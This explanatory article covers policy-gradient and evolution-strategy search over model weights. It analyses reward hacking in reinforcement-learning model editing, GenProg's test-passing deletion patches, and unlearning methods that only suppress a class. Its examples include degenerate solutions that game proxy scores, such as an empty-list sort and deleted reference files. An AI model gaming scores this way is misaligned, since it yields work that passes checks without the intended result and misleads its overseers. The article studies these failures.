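# Reward hacking and degenerate solutions in policy-gradient search over model weights

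## What is a policy-gradient search over a model's weights?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Ordinary training uses a measure of error that has a derivative, and the derivative gives the direction in which to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. Sometimes a designer has only a score without a derivative. For example, they may want a language model to solve more arithmetic puzzles, or an image classifier to stop recognising one class, and can only run the changed model and count its successes. A policy-gradient search improves the weights using only that score. It makes random choices, scores the results, and shifts the probabilities so that choices with better scores become more likely.

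The base model is the trained model before the search changes it, and an edit is the difference between the changed weights and the base model's weights. The search policy is the network or probability distribution that proposes edits, and it is trained during the search. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that the search maximises in place of what its designer wants. For example, in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) want a language model to give correct answers, but they train it on questions without an answer key. Slightly altered copies of the model answer the same question, and each answer scores 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it does not, so a wrong answer scores 1 when most copies agree on it.

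### The score-function gradient

Write x for a random choice, p(x; φ) for its probability, φ for the adjustable parameters behind that probability, and R(x) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is the average reward:

J(φ) = Σ p(x; φ) R(x)

Only p depends on φ, so the gradient is Σ ∇p(x; φ) R(x). Nobody can estimate that sum by sampling as it stands, because the terms ∇p are not probabilities. The way round is to multiply and divide by p, and to use the fact that ∇p / p is the derivative of log p:

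∇J(φ) = Σ p(x; φ) R(x) ∇log p(x; φ) = E[ R(x) ∇log p(x; φ) ]

The right-hand side is now an average over choices that the search makes anyway, so the gradient can be estimated by drawing N of them, computing R(x) ∇log p(x; φ) for each, and taking the mean. Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, gives this derivation and notes that statisticians call ∇log p the score function, where "score" has nothing to do with the reward. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named algorithms of this type REINFORCE.

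The derivation doesn't use the derivative of the reward R, so R can be a count, a pass-or-fail result, or a person's rating, and the model under test can be a black box.

For example, a search policy might choose between two edits, picking A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, where p is its only parameter. Then ∇log p(x) is 1/p when it picks A and −1/(1 − p) when it picks B. The average of R(x)∇log p(x) is R(A) − R(B), which is the rate at which expected reward rises with p. An estimate from a single draw can be far from this average. With p = 0.5 and rewards of 101 for A and 100 for B, the true gradient is 1, but a draw of A gives 202 and a draw of B gives −200.

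Subtracting a number b, called a baseline, from every reward before multiplying can reduce this noise. The average gradient estimate stays the same as long as b doesn't depend on the choice just drawn. This is because the extra term averages to b Σ ∇p(x; φ), which is 0 because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the derivative of a constant is 0. In the example, b = 100.5 makes the estimate from either draw exactly 1, which removes the noise. Most algorithms use a running or predicted average of the reward as the baseline.

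Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average gradient, so the absolute level of the reward gives the search no information. An edit only needs to score better than the alternatives for its probability to rise.

### Edits as actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward. In the most literal policy-gradient search over a model's weights, the action is an edit to those weights. *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (Malik, 2026) describes two environments of this kind: MaskWorld, where the agent scales the weights of one layer, and ShiftWorld, where it adds to them. At each step, a small policy network receives the layer's current weights and proposes a change. The environment applies the change, runs the edited model on a batch of data and gives the agent a reward, but no gradient of the edited model.

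The search policy draws the edit at random, and Malik also draws a new batch of data at each step, so the same edit can get different rewards at different times. The reward is a weighted sum of a utility term, which measures how well the model keeps its general performance, and a second term for the goal of the edit. Both terms are accuracies on labelled examples, so the edit's effects on other inputs don't change the reward.

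The main obstacle is size. Editing a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights requires a million numbers per action. Malik uses a technique from LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method, and has the agent propose two thin matrices whose product is the edit. With an inner dimension of 4, that takes 8,000 numbers. Even so, Malik reports that editing every layer remains infeasible because the policy's training becomes too unstable. The experiments use only small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for toxic comments.

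Malik trains the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adds a baseline and clipping to the plain gradient. The baseline is usually a second network's prediction of the expected reward. For clipping, the algorithm divides the probability of each sampled action under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Once this ratio has moved outside a narrow band (commonly 0.8 to 1.2) in the direction the reward favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. Clipping restrains each step only relative to the policy just before it, so many small steps can still take the policy far from its starting point.

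### Noise on the weights

Evolution strategies (ES) search without an agent. The search policy is a normal distribution centred on the current weights, and each sample is a complete copy of the model with noise added to its weights.

Let μ be the centre, σ the noise scale, and ε a vector of independent standard normal numbers, one for each weight. A copy has weights w = μ + σε. For a Gaussian, log p(w; μ) is −‖w − μ‖² / 2σ² plus a constant, where ‖w − μ‖² means the sum of the squared differences. Its gradient with respect to μ is (w − μ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Put that into the score-function formula:

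∇J(μ) = (1/σ) E[ R(μ + σε) ε ]

So the estimate is the average of reward times noise, divided by the noise scale. With N copies and a learning rate α, the update is

μ ← μ + α · (1/Nσ) · Σ Rᵢ εᵢ

For example, a search over a single weight w might have μ = 2, σ = 0.1 and a reward of −(w − 3)², which peaks at w = 3. Noise of +1 gives w = 2.1 and a reward of −0.81, and noise of −1 gives w = 1.9 and a reward of −1.21. Reward times noise sums to −0.81 + 1.21 = 0.40, and dividing by Nσ = 0.2 gives an estimated slope of 2, which matches the true slope at w = 2. The calculation uses only the two reward values, so it doesn't require the reward's formula.

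This version of the policy gradient comes from Sehnke, Osendorfer and colleagues' *Parameter-exploring Policy Gradients* (2010), though the group had presented the method earlier in *Policy Gradients with Parameter-Based Exploration for Control*. They were working on robot control. A standard policy gradient draws a random action at every time step, and the noise in its gradient estimate grows with the length of the episode. Sehnke and colleagues drew the controller's weights once, at the start, and let the controller act deterministically after that. They also scored weights in mirrored pairs, μ + ε and μ − ε, as in the example above, and found that this improved both speed and final performance. Their search learns both the centre and the width of the bell curve. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) calls the distribution over weights a "hyperpolicy"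 and keeps its width fixed, as most of the recent work does.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) traces evolution strategies to 1973 and notes that the same Gaussian estimator is also known as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, from 1992. The paper describes the objective as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original reward. The blur lets the method handle a reward such as accuracy, which moves in jumps and has no useful derivative. It also means that the search maximises the average reward of the perturbed copies, which can differ from the reward of the model at the centre.

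For some years the method was used only on networks of at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied it to every weight of language models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 noisy copies per update. Each copy wrote its answers by always taking the most probable next word, so the only randomness was in the weights. They also rescaled the 30 rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which builds in a baseline, and absorbed the factor 1/σ into the learning rate. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made the noise a product of thin matrices, which let them run populations of more than a million. They also proved that as the number of weights d grows, the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient for a broad class of objectives, provided σ shrinks faster than 1/√d.

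The update receives only one number from each copy, the total reward for everything the copy did during its test. This number does not identify which weights, or which part of the behaviour, produced the reward.

### Tokens as actions

Most reinforcement learning of language models needs no random edits to the weights, because a language model is already a policy whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words). It writes by assigning probabilities to the next token, drawing one, and repeating. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and backpropagation computes the derivative of that sum with respect to every weight. Training then applies the score-function formula directly, multiplying these derivatives by the reward minus a baseline and taking a step in the resulting direction.

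In this case, the randomness comes from sampling tokens, and the weights stay fixed while the model writes. The reward usually depends on the finished text, which is scored either by a checker that compares the answer with a known solution or by a second model trained to imitate human ratings. The edit is the total change to the weights after many policy-gradient updates, rather than a sample from a distribution over edits.

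PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are the usual algorithms. GRPO drops PPO's second network and computes the baseline from a group of the model's answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are correct and earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

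*Iterative RandOpt* (Gan and Isola, 2026) sorts training methods by whether they explore in action space, as PPO and GRPO do, or in weight space, as ES does. The division is useful, but some methods don't fit neatly into either group. An agent like Malik's explores in action space, but its actions are changes to weights. Hao and colleagues combine the two differently, adding noise to the weights to produce varied answers and then learning from those answers with a GRPO-style token-level update. Results from one kind of search do not necessarily hold for another, and experiments are needed to determine whether ES and GRPO differ in their tendency to exploit a flawed reward.

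### When the score rises and the model does not improve

Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises without producing what the designer wanted, or at its expense. The majority-vote reward can be hacked this way, because copies that answered "7" to every question would agree perfectly and earn the maximum reward. Hao and colleagues guard against something like this by discarding questions on which agreement is too close to complete. Reward hacking requires no cunning, since the update is an average of reward times noise and moves the weights towards whatever scored higher.

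A destructive edit raises the proxy reward by breaking the model's general abilities. For example, if the reward is the share of dangerous requests that a language model does not answer with usable instructions, an edit that turns all its output into gibberish earns the maximum reward.

An uninformative edit leaves the model's behaviour nearly unchanged, or satisfies the measure without the intended change. Suppose a classifier gets 18 of 20 test images right, and an edit corrects its answer on one borderline image. Accuracy rises from 90 to 95 per cent, but the classifier is for practical purposes the same. Or suppose the aim is to make a model forget a fact, and the test searches its reply for a particular name. A model that learns to give the person's nickname instead passes the test but retains the fact. This second case is fully reward hacking, while the first is closer to a measurement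 error that the search has picked up. The proxy reward rose in both cases, as it did with the gibberish, so detecting the problem requires some other test.

### Two measures of how far a model has moved

Designers who distrust a proxy reward often add a penalty for moving the model away from the base model. They measure the distance by comparing either the two models' behavior or their weights.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio P/Q, and average these logarithms using the probabilities in P:

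KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the base model answers a question with "yes" and "no" at 50 per cent each, and the edited model answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time, the divergence of the edited model from the base model is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the order matters. The output KL compares the edited model's answers with the base model's on a given set of prompts. The search KL compares the current distribution over edits with the one the search started from, so it exists only where the search has such a distribution.

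The norm of an edit measures its size in the weights, and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Sarkar and colleagues use it, under its usual name, the Frobenius norm, to measure distances between weight matrices. An edit that changes one weight by 0.3 and another by −0.4 has a norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. So does an edit that changes a million weights by 0.0005 each. A norm penalty grows with this size, and is usually the sum of squares without the root, which is 0.25 for both edits.

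The norm of a weight edit does not reliably indicate how large a KL divergence it causes in the outputs. Sehnke and colleagues remarked that very different weights can produce very similar behaviour, and vice versa. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 is an edit with a large norm, but the outputs stay exactly the same and the KL divergence is 0. A tiny change to a weight on which every output depends can cause a large KL divergence.

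## How can a wrecked model earn a higher reward than a working one?

The reward in Malik's experiments includes no KL or norm penalty, so only the part that counts correct answers protects the network's abilities. We can therefore calculate from the published accuracies how much reward a search would gain or lose by wrecking the network.

### The two editing tasks

For the digit task, Malik trained a small image classifier on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and then trained an agent to make it stop recognising the digit 7 while still recognising the other nine. The agent edits a single layer with 128 × 32 = 4,096 weights, and for this task it proposes its edits as two thin matrices. In MaskWorld it multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a weight or set it to zero but cannot enlarge it or flip its sign. In ShiftWorld it adds a number between −0.05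 and 0.05 to each weight.

The reward is

R = αU + βO

where U is the utility term, here the share of retained-digit images that the edited network classifies correctly, and O is the same share for images of the digit 7. Malik sets α = 3 and β = −2. Because β is negative, the network loses reward for recognising sevens. Each episode in the main experiments consists of one edit, which the environment scores on 1,024 images.

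The bias task starts from a toxic-comment classifier that Malik deliberately trained to associate words such as "black" with toxicity. The agent edits only the 32 weights in the last layer and directly proposes a number for each. U is accuracy on ordinary comments, and O is accuracy on a set of synthetic comments that exposes the bias. Both reward coefficients are positive, with α = 1 and β = 3.

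The agent is a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Malik trains it with the PPO code from an open-source library and leaves most settings at their defaults. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, those defaults put no limit on the KL divergence between updates and give no bonus for varied choices. PPO's clipping doesn't limit the distance from the base model. The bounds on the actions restrict the edit, but within them a large edit carries no greater penalty than a small one.

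On a separate test set, the edited classifier recognised none of the sevens in MaskWorld and 0.06 per cent of them in ShiftWorld, down from 89.6 per cent. An accuracy of 0 doesn't prove that the network has lost what it knew about sevens. Accuracy on the retained digits rose slightly in both environments, from 92.8 to 93.5 per cent. In the bias task, accuracy on the synthetic comments rose from 55.4 per cent to 61.8 in MaskWorld and 62.5 in ShiftWorld, while accuracy on ordinary comments fell by about one point. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer did worse on both sets, with 55.5 per cent on the synthetic comments and 81.2 per cent on the ordinary ones. All figures are averages over five runs. By these measures, none of the edits in the main results was destructive.

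### When wrecking pays

Suppose instead that an edit makes the digit classifier give the same answer to every image. In MaskWorld, the agent can do this in one action by multiplying all 4,096 weights in the layer by 0. The layer's output then no longer depends on the image, so neither does the network's answer. If that answer is one of the nine retained digits, the network's accuracy is about 0.11 (one in nine) on retained images and 0 on sevens.

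The table compares the rewards the formula gives for this wrecked network, the unedited one, and the MaskWorld edit that Malik's agent found, first with Malik's own reward weights and then with a smaller α.

| Network | Retained digits | Digit 7 | Reward at α = 3, β = −2 | Reward at α = 1, β = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.928 | 0.896 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Always gives one retained digit | 0.11 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
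| MaskWorld edit | 0.935 | 0 | 2.81 | 0.94 |

Wrecking the network lowers the reward from 0.99 to 0.33 when α = 3, but the same damage raises it from −0.86 to 0.11 when α = 1. The network is equally useless in both cases, but with α = 1 the reward gives its lost abilities less weight relative to the bonus for failing on sevens.

The crossover between the two cases comes from asking when the wrecked network earns more than the unedited one:

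0.111α > 0.928α − 0.896|β|

0.896|β| > 0.817α

|β| / α > 0.91

Malik's setting has a ratio of 0.67, which is safe, but not by a wide margin. The threshold depends on how the network is wrecked. A network that guesses at random gets a tenth of everything right, which moves the threshold to about 1.04. A network that always answers "7" gets every seven right and every retained digit wrong, and it always earns less than the unedited network.

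Partial damage can raise the reward at much lower ratios of |β| to α. Removing the digit 7 completely adds 0.896|β| to the reward, so the edit is a net gain if the drop in retained accuracy subtracts less than that. With α = 3 and β = −2, an edit that erases the sevens can lose more than half of the network's retained accuracy and still earn a higher reward than the unedited network, as long as retained accuracy stays above 0.33.

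The bias task has no such crossover. If half the comments in each set are toxic, a network that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of 0.5 on both, and earns 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.0. The unedited network earns 2.5. Increasing β doesn't close the gap, because the unedited network is also better than 0.5 on the synthetic comments. Wrecking the network can raise the reward in the digit task because one term of the reward increases with wrong answers, which a wrecked network easily produces.

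Even a reward based only on correct answers can favour a model that always gives the same answer, if that answer is common enough. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, ran a search of this kind on language models without changing any weights. They gave each copy of a frozen model a random, fixed preference for some tokens over others, kept the copies that scored best on a small sample, and took a majority vote among them. On a chemistry test that asks for the class of a reaction, this method scored 42.7 per cent, against 39.4 per cent for a similar search that added noise to the weights. It did so by naming the most common class more often. When accuracy was averaged across classes, so that each counted equally, it scored lower than the noisy-weight search, at 26.7 against 29.7 per cent. With a weaker model on the same test, both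 the noisy-weight search and plain majority voting scored lower than a constant answer would have.

### Why a search can miss the best edit

In the table, the edit that makes the model forget only the digit 7 earns the highest reward under both sets of weights. A search that compared every possible edit would therefore choose it. A policy-gradient search compares only the edits it samples, and how strongly it moves towards an edit depends on how often it samples that edit.

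The simplest case is a search policy that chooses among a few fixed options. Each option has an adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number (a rule called softmax). Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the rate at which each number changes under the average gradient:

rate = probability × advantage

An option's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. Training only slightly raises the probability of an option that is almost never sampled, even if its advantage is large.

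This example uses α = 1, β = −2 and invented frequencies: 1 edit in 100 wrecks the network, 1 in 10,000 removes only the digit 7, and the rest change nothing. The average reward is then about −0.85, close to that of the unedited network. The wrecking edit has an advantage of 0.96, so the push towards it is 0.01 × 0.96 = 0.0096. The targeted edit has an advantage of 1.79, nearly twice as large, but it is so rare that the push towards it is 0.0001 × 1.79 = 0.00018. The push towards wrecking is therefore 54 times stronger.

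Sampling makes this worse in practice. Malik's agent collects 256 edits between updates. At the assumed rates, a batch contains two or three wrecking edits on average, but only about one batch in 40 contains a targeted edit. The other 39 provide no evidence that any edit is better than wrecking the model.

Once wrecking has become common, the search corrects itself only very slowly, even though the targeted edit still has the higher reward. Edits that change nothing score worse than the wrecks, and as long as some of them remain, they lower the average reward. This gives wrecking a positive advantage even when it is already the usual choice. The targeted edit has a larger advantage, but the update multiplies that advantage by the edit's probability, which is tiny. With exact gradients and the assumed rates, wrecking rises from 1 to 99 per cent of the samples, and the targeted edit then needs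 more than a thousand times as long as that rise took to overtake it.

Mei and Osband illustrate the same trap with three options that earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which the search initially chooses with probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 per cent. The search uses exact gradients, so sampling error plays no part, yet it first moves towards the second-best option and needs more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it. Ordinary policy gradient eventually reaches the best option in this setting, but a search with a limited budget may stop long before that.

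They also propose a remedy that gives more weight to choices that were both unlikely and better than average, and reduces the influence of rare bad ones. They prove that it converges to the best option when each option has its own parameter, but they also give a counterexample where it fails when options share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In a test with MNIST digits, it still recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient. A method like this would help with the digit 7, where the highest-scoring edit is also the wanted one, but not in cases where a wrecked model has the highest score.

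With α = 3, wrecking the model now has a negative advantage, so the search moves away from it, and does so sooner when wrecks are more common. At these settings, the more likely failure is that the search learns to leave the network unchanged.

### How common are destructive edits?

The argument depends on the assumed rates, and measurements on real networks vary enormously. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports an extreme case. Language models wrote the weights of small game-playing networks directly, and standard PPO then updated those weights to improve the play. Success on held-out games fell from 0.50 to 0.01. By the first checkpoint, PPO had moved the weights by only about 10⁻⁴ overall, and a random change of the same size to the same weights did as much harm. Almost any edit to a network like that is destructive. This wasn't reward hacking, since the networks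 played badly by any measure, but it shows that a very small change to the weights can wreck a network.

The fragility came from those particular weights, not from small networks in general. When the experimenters asked for weights that could withstand noise, two of the language models produced networks that kept most of their success under noise about 10,000 times as large as the amount that halved the standard networks' success.

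Useful edits seem to be much more common in large language models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and counted how often the noisy copy beat the original on a given task. The share of better copies rose steadily with model size, and on some tasks most of the copies were better. Their method based on this result, which keeps the best copies and combines their answers by vote, failed on a model with 0.1 billion weights. Malik's networks are much smaller still, which is some reason to expect that useful edits to them are rare.

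Counting the copies that score better can also hide damage. Gan and Isola found that the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others. A search that scores only one task would reward those changes without measuring the harm to other tasks.

It is less clear why the noise helps. Dufour and colleagues reproduced the improvements from voting, but also got most of them by disturbing a single block of the network, or by leaving the weights alone and biasing the output. The success of voting is therefore weak evidence that better weights are common near the base model. These results don't rule that out, and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) offers some support for it. The study first measured how large a region of weight space produced each of nine behaviours, then tried 300 random changes, kept the 20 best and checked them on new data. More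 of the 20 held up for behaviours with larger regions.

None of these experiments measured how often a random edit removes one ability and leaves the other nine intact, which is the rate that matters for the digit task. This rate is probably lower than the rate of general improvement, since the edit has to meet two conditions at once, but that is a guess.

### The damage in the ablations

Malik's ablations, which change one setting at a time, come closest to a direct test. They start from two-step episodes, in which the agent edits the layer twice. On the validation images, the unedited network scores 0.923 on the retained digits and 0.910 on the sevens.

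MaskWorld was stable. Its retained accuracy stayed above 0.91 for every choice of α and β, and fell only to 0.89 with four-step episodes. ShiftWorld was much more fragile. With α = 3 and one-step episodes it kept a retained accuracy of 0.93, but with two steps this fell to about 0.80, and with four steps to 0.75. When Malik reduced α to 1 in the two-step version, it fell to 0.70. (At α = 10 it stayed at 0.92, but the network went on recognising most of the sevens.)

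At α = 1 and β = −2, the ratio |β|/α is 2, more than twice the crossover value, and a completely wrecked network would have earned about one point more reward than the unedited one. But the search stopped well short of collapse. Retained accuracy averaged 0.70, compared with about 0.11 for a collapsed network. The spread across the five runs was only 0.08, and a single run at 0.11 would have made it several times larger, so none of the runs collapsed. A network that had lost two more digits along with the 7 would score about 0.72, but the averages aren't enough to tell whether the damage was concentrated in a few digits or spread over all nine.

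The frequency argument predicted a worse result, probably because it allowed only three kinds of edit. Real edits vary continuously. An edit that makes the network miss a few more sevens already scores slightly better than no edit, so the search can improve step by step without finding the targeted edit by chance. Many of those steps will also harm other digits a little. At α = 1, the two-step search earned a reward of 0.70, up from −0.90 for the unedited network. A clean edit would have earned about 0.93, so the search achieved almost nine-tenths of the possible gain while losing nearly a quarter of the network's retained accuracy. Repairing that damage would have added much less reward than the search had already gained.

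The crossover ratio therefore marks the point past which total destruction earns a higher reward than doing nothing, but it doesn't predict how much damage a search will do. ShiftWorld lost accuracy at α = 3 too, which is below the crossover. This is consistent with the calculation that an edit that removes the sevens can raise the reward even if it also destroys a great deal of other accuracy.

Malik's simpler explanation for the damage in longer episodes is that the agent may just have been undertrained. Every run had the same total number of steps, so an agent with four-step episodes saw a quarter as many episodes as an agent with one-step episodes. Malik expects the damage to disappear with enough training, but the ablations don't include a longer run to test this. Another possibility is that the edits add up. If each step starts from the result of the last, four shifts of up to 0.05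 can move a weight by 0.2, and the reward has no penalty for the distance. Scoring each edit on more images made no consistent difference to retained accuracy, which in ShiftWorld was 0.82 with 256 images, 0.84 with 512 and 0.81 with 1,024.

### An older case: program repair by deletion

Searches over computer programs ran into the same problem well before anyone tried such a search on language models. GenProg was an evolutionary system for repairing faulty programs. It made random changes to the code, tested the resulting versions, and bred further candidates from those that passed the most tests. Like Malik's agent, it received only a score, though it didn't use a policy gradient.

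*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an evaluation in which researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, along with tests that checked whether its output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it had no numbers out of order. In another experiment, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched a set of stored files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and to every other candidate.

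That collection consists of surprising stories solicited from colleagues, so it can't show how often this happened. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) reports counts for GenProg, whose developers had reported repairs for 55 out of 105 defects. Qi and colleagues found 110 GenProg patches that passed their tests, and 104 of those amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or returning early. GenProg had produced a correct repair for only 2 of the 105 defects. Some of the tests checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, whatever it printed.

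They then wrote a system that could only remove functionality. It found correct patches for 3 defects and test-passing patches for 27, compared with 2 and 18 for GenProg. When they reran GenProg with tests that caught its bad patches, it produced no patches at all. One explanation they consider is that GenProg's search space held very few correct repairs. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could make only 3 of those patches. Another is that most of the faulty programs initially failed only one test, so there were no intermediate scores to guide the search towards a real repair.

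Program repair still uses this kind of score. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes a system in which a language model guides the changes and each candidate's fitness is the share of tests it passes. The system also records which tests each candidate passes, so it can distinguish programs that have equal scores but fail different tests. But a sorting program that returned an empty list would still pass every test if the tests checked only the order of the output.

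## When does a high-scoring edit tell us nothing?

The damage in Malik's ablations was visible in the published accuracies. An uninformative edit can't be detected this way, because the reward rises and general performance doesn't drop.

### An edit that does almost nothing

In one ablation, Malik raised α to 10 and left β at −2. The ShiftWorld agent then produced networks that recognised 92.4 per cent of the retained digits but also 81.2 per cent of the sevens. The table gives the reward at these settings for that edit, no edit, and two other edits from the same ablations.

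| Network | Retained digits | Digit 7 | Reward at α = 10, β = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.923 | 0.910 | 7.41 |
| ShiftWorld edit, trained at α = 10 | 0.924 | 0.812 | 7.62 |
| MaskWorld edit, trained at α = 10 | 0.919 | 0 | 9.19 |
| ShiftWorld edit, trained at α = 3 with one-step episodes | 0.929 | 0 | 9.29 |

The search raised the reward by 0.21, about a ninth of the 1.87 that an edit in the same layer could have achieved. The agent could have reached the better weights, since its limits on each action were the same as in the one-step version. The reward of 7.62 out of a possible 10 looks respectable only because the utility term gives 9.23 to an unchanged network.

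The five runs varied too little for any of them to have succeeded. The spread across them was 0.087. If that is a standard deviation, no run can have been more than 0.17 below the mean, so all five networks still recognised at least 64 per cent of the sevens.

One likely reason the search stopped there is that the reward penalises side effects heavily. At α = 10, an edit that loses one point of retained accuracy has to take five points off the sevens to keep the reward unchanged. At α = 3 it needs only 1.5 points, and there ShiftWorld removed the sevens completely. Malik also tried α = 3 with β = −1, which requires 3 points. An average of 58 per cent of the sevens survived in those runs, with large differences between them. So the search changed less as the penalty for side effects rose.

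That can't be the whole explanation, because the MaskWorld agent, which multiplies weights instead of adding to them, removed the sevens at all these settings. Its learning rate was ten times higher, so the ShiftWorld agent may have needed longer training. The agents may also have started with different networks, because an untrained policy's average output is usually close to zero, and multiplying weights by zero erases them while adding zero leaves them unchanged. The MaskWorld agent may therefore have begun with a network that recognised nothing and learned to restore nine digits, while the ShiftWorld agent began with a working network and had to learn to stop it recognising sevens. The published accuracies describe only the finished edits, so they can't show whether either explanation is right.

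### Suppression without removal

A classifier retrained from scratch without any sevens never answers "7", so its accuracy on sevens is 0. A classifier that can still tell sevens from other digits internally, but no longer answers "7", also has an accuracy of 0 on sevens. Accuracy depends only on the final answers, so it can't distinguish the two classifiers.

Suppression can require changing only one number. The last layer of a digit classifier computes a score for each digit, and the network outputs the digit with the highest score. Subtracting 1,000 from the score for "7" takes accuracy on sevens to 0 without changing anything else. Accuracy on the other digits can't fall, and will probably rise a little, because a 1 that used to be classified as a 7 is now classified as the digit with the second-highest score. With Malik's main settings of α = 3 and β = −2, this change would earn a reward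 of at least 2.79, compared with 2.81 for the MaskWorld agent's edit to 4,096 weights.

Retained accuracy rose slightly in Malik's experiments, as it would under suppression. But it can also rise when the network has no knowledge of the class, so the increase isn't evidence for either explanation.

The structure of the network gives firmer evidence. Malik's agent edits the second of three fully connected layers, which turns 128 numbers into 32. The base model could recognise about 90 per cent of sevens from those 128 numbers. The layers that produce them are the same before and after the edit, so whatever information they carry about sevens is still there. The edit may have removed this information from the layer's 32 outputs, but Malik measured only accuracy, which can't show whether it did.

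A linear probe can test whether a network still holds information about a forgotten class. The tester freezes the network and trains a new linear classifier on the outputs of an inner layer, using examples of every class, including the forgotten one. If the new classifier recognises the forgotten class, the inner layer still separates it from the others.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to evaluate several standard methods of making an image classifier forget a class. Most of these methods train the network further with ordinary gradients, and none is a policy-gradient search. The table shows results, all in percentages, for a ResNet-18 network that had to forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

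| Network | Retained classes | Forgotten class | Forgotten class, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 94.7 | 0 | 77.4 |
| Random labels for the forgotten class | 92.9 | 0 | 92.5 |
| SalUn (random labels, only the most relevant weights) | 93.2 | 0 | 92.6 |
| SCRUB (imitates the original on retained classes only) | 91.4 | 0 | 74.8 |
| NegGrad+ (raises the error on the forgotten class) | 92.9 | 0 | 67.1 |
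| SVD (removes directions associated with the class) | 92.0 | 0 | 61.8 |

By accuracy alone, all five methods succeeded. Under the probe, the two random-label methods had lost almost nothing.

The probe reached 77.4 per cent on the forgotten class even in a retrained network that had never seen it, because features learned from nine classes also help to identify a tenth. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence by itself that a network has kept the class, and the score is more useful when compared with a retrained network's. The random-label methods scored 15 points above the retrained network, which suggests that traces of the class survived. SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD scored below it, so in this setting the probe gives no reason to think that they only suppressed the class.

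The methods look worse in other settings. When the network had to forget three classes, every method led to a higher probe score than retraining. With 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the probe scored 30 per cent on the retrained network and between 54 and 64 per cent on the others. But when the network had to forget a single class of CIFAR-100, the probe scored 85 per cent on the retrained network, higher than the 75 per cent on the original, so its scores on the other networks supported no conclusion.

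Gao and colleagues also ran the methods on the last layer alone. With random labels, this gave 0 per cent accuracy on the forgotten class and 93.4 per cent on the others, slightly better than changing the whole network. The edit matched or beat the full methods on both accuracies, even though it left the inner layers untouched and so can't have removed anything from them.

In a well-trained classifier, the last layer's weights for a class point in roughly the same direction as the average inner features of that class. After unlearning, this stays true for the retained classes, but the weights for the forgotten class point elsewhere. Gao and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, raising the error on one class turns its weights to point directly away from its features, so images of that class get the lowest possible match for their own label.

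To block this route, they forced each class's last-layer weights to equal its average features throughout unlearning. The random-label method's accuracy on the forgotten class then rose from 0 to 81 per cent, so most of its apparent forgetting had probably come from the misaligned last layer. UNSIR, which damages the network with noise and then repairs it with retained data, did much better under the same restriction. Its accuracy on the forgotten class was 13 per cent, or 31 per cent under the probe, and it lost about two points of accuracy on the retained classes.

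A probe could still be learning the class afresh from its training examples. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) avoided training a new classifier. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into separate features, to find features specific to the forgotten class, and then adjusted those features while the network ran. This restored recognition of the forgotten class at high rates for most of the 12 image-classifier unlearning methods tested.

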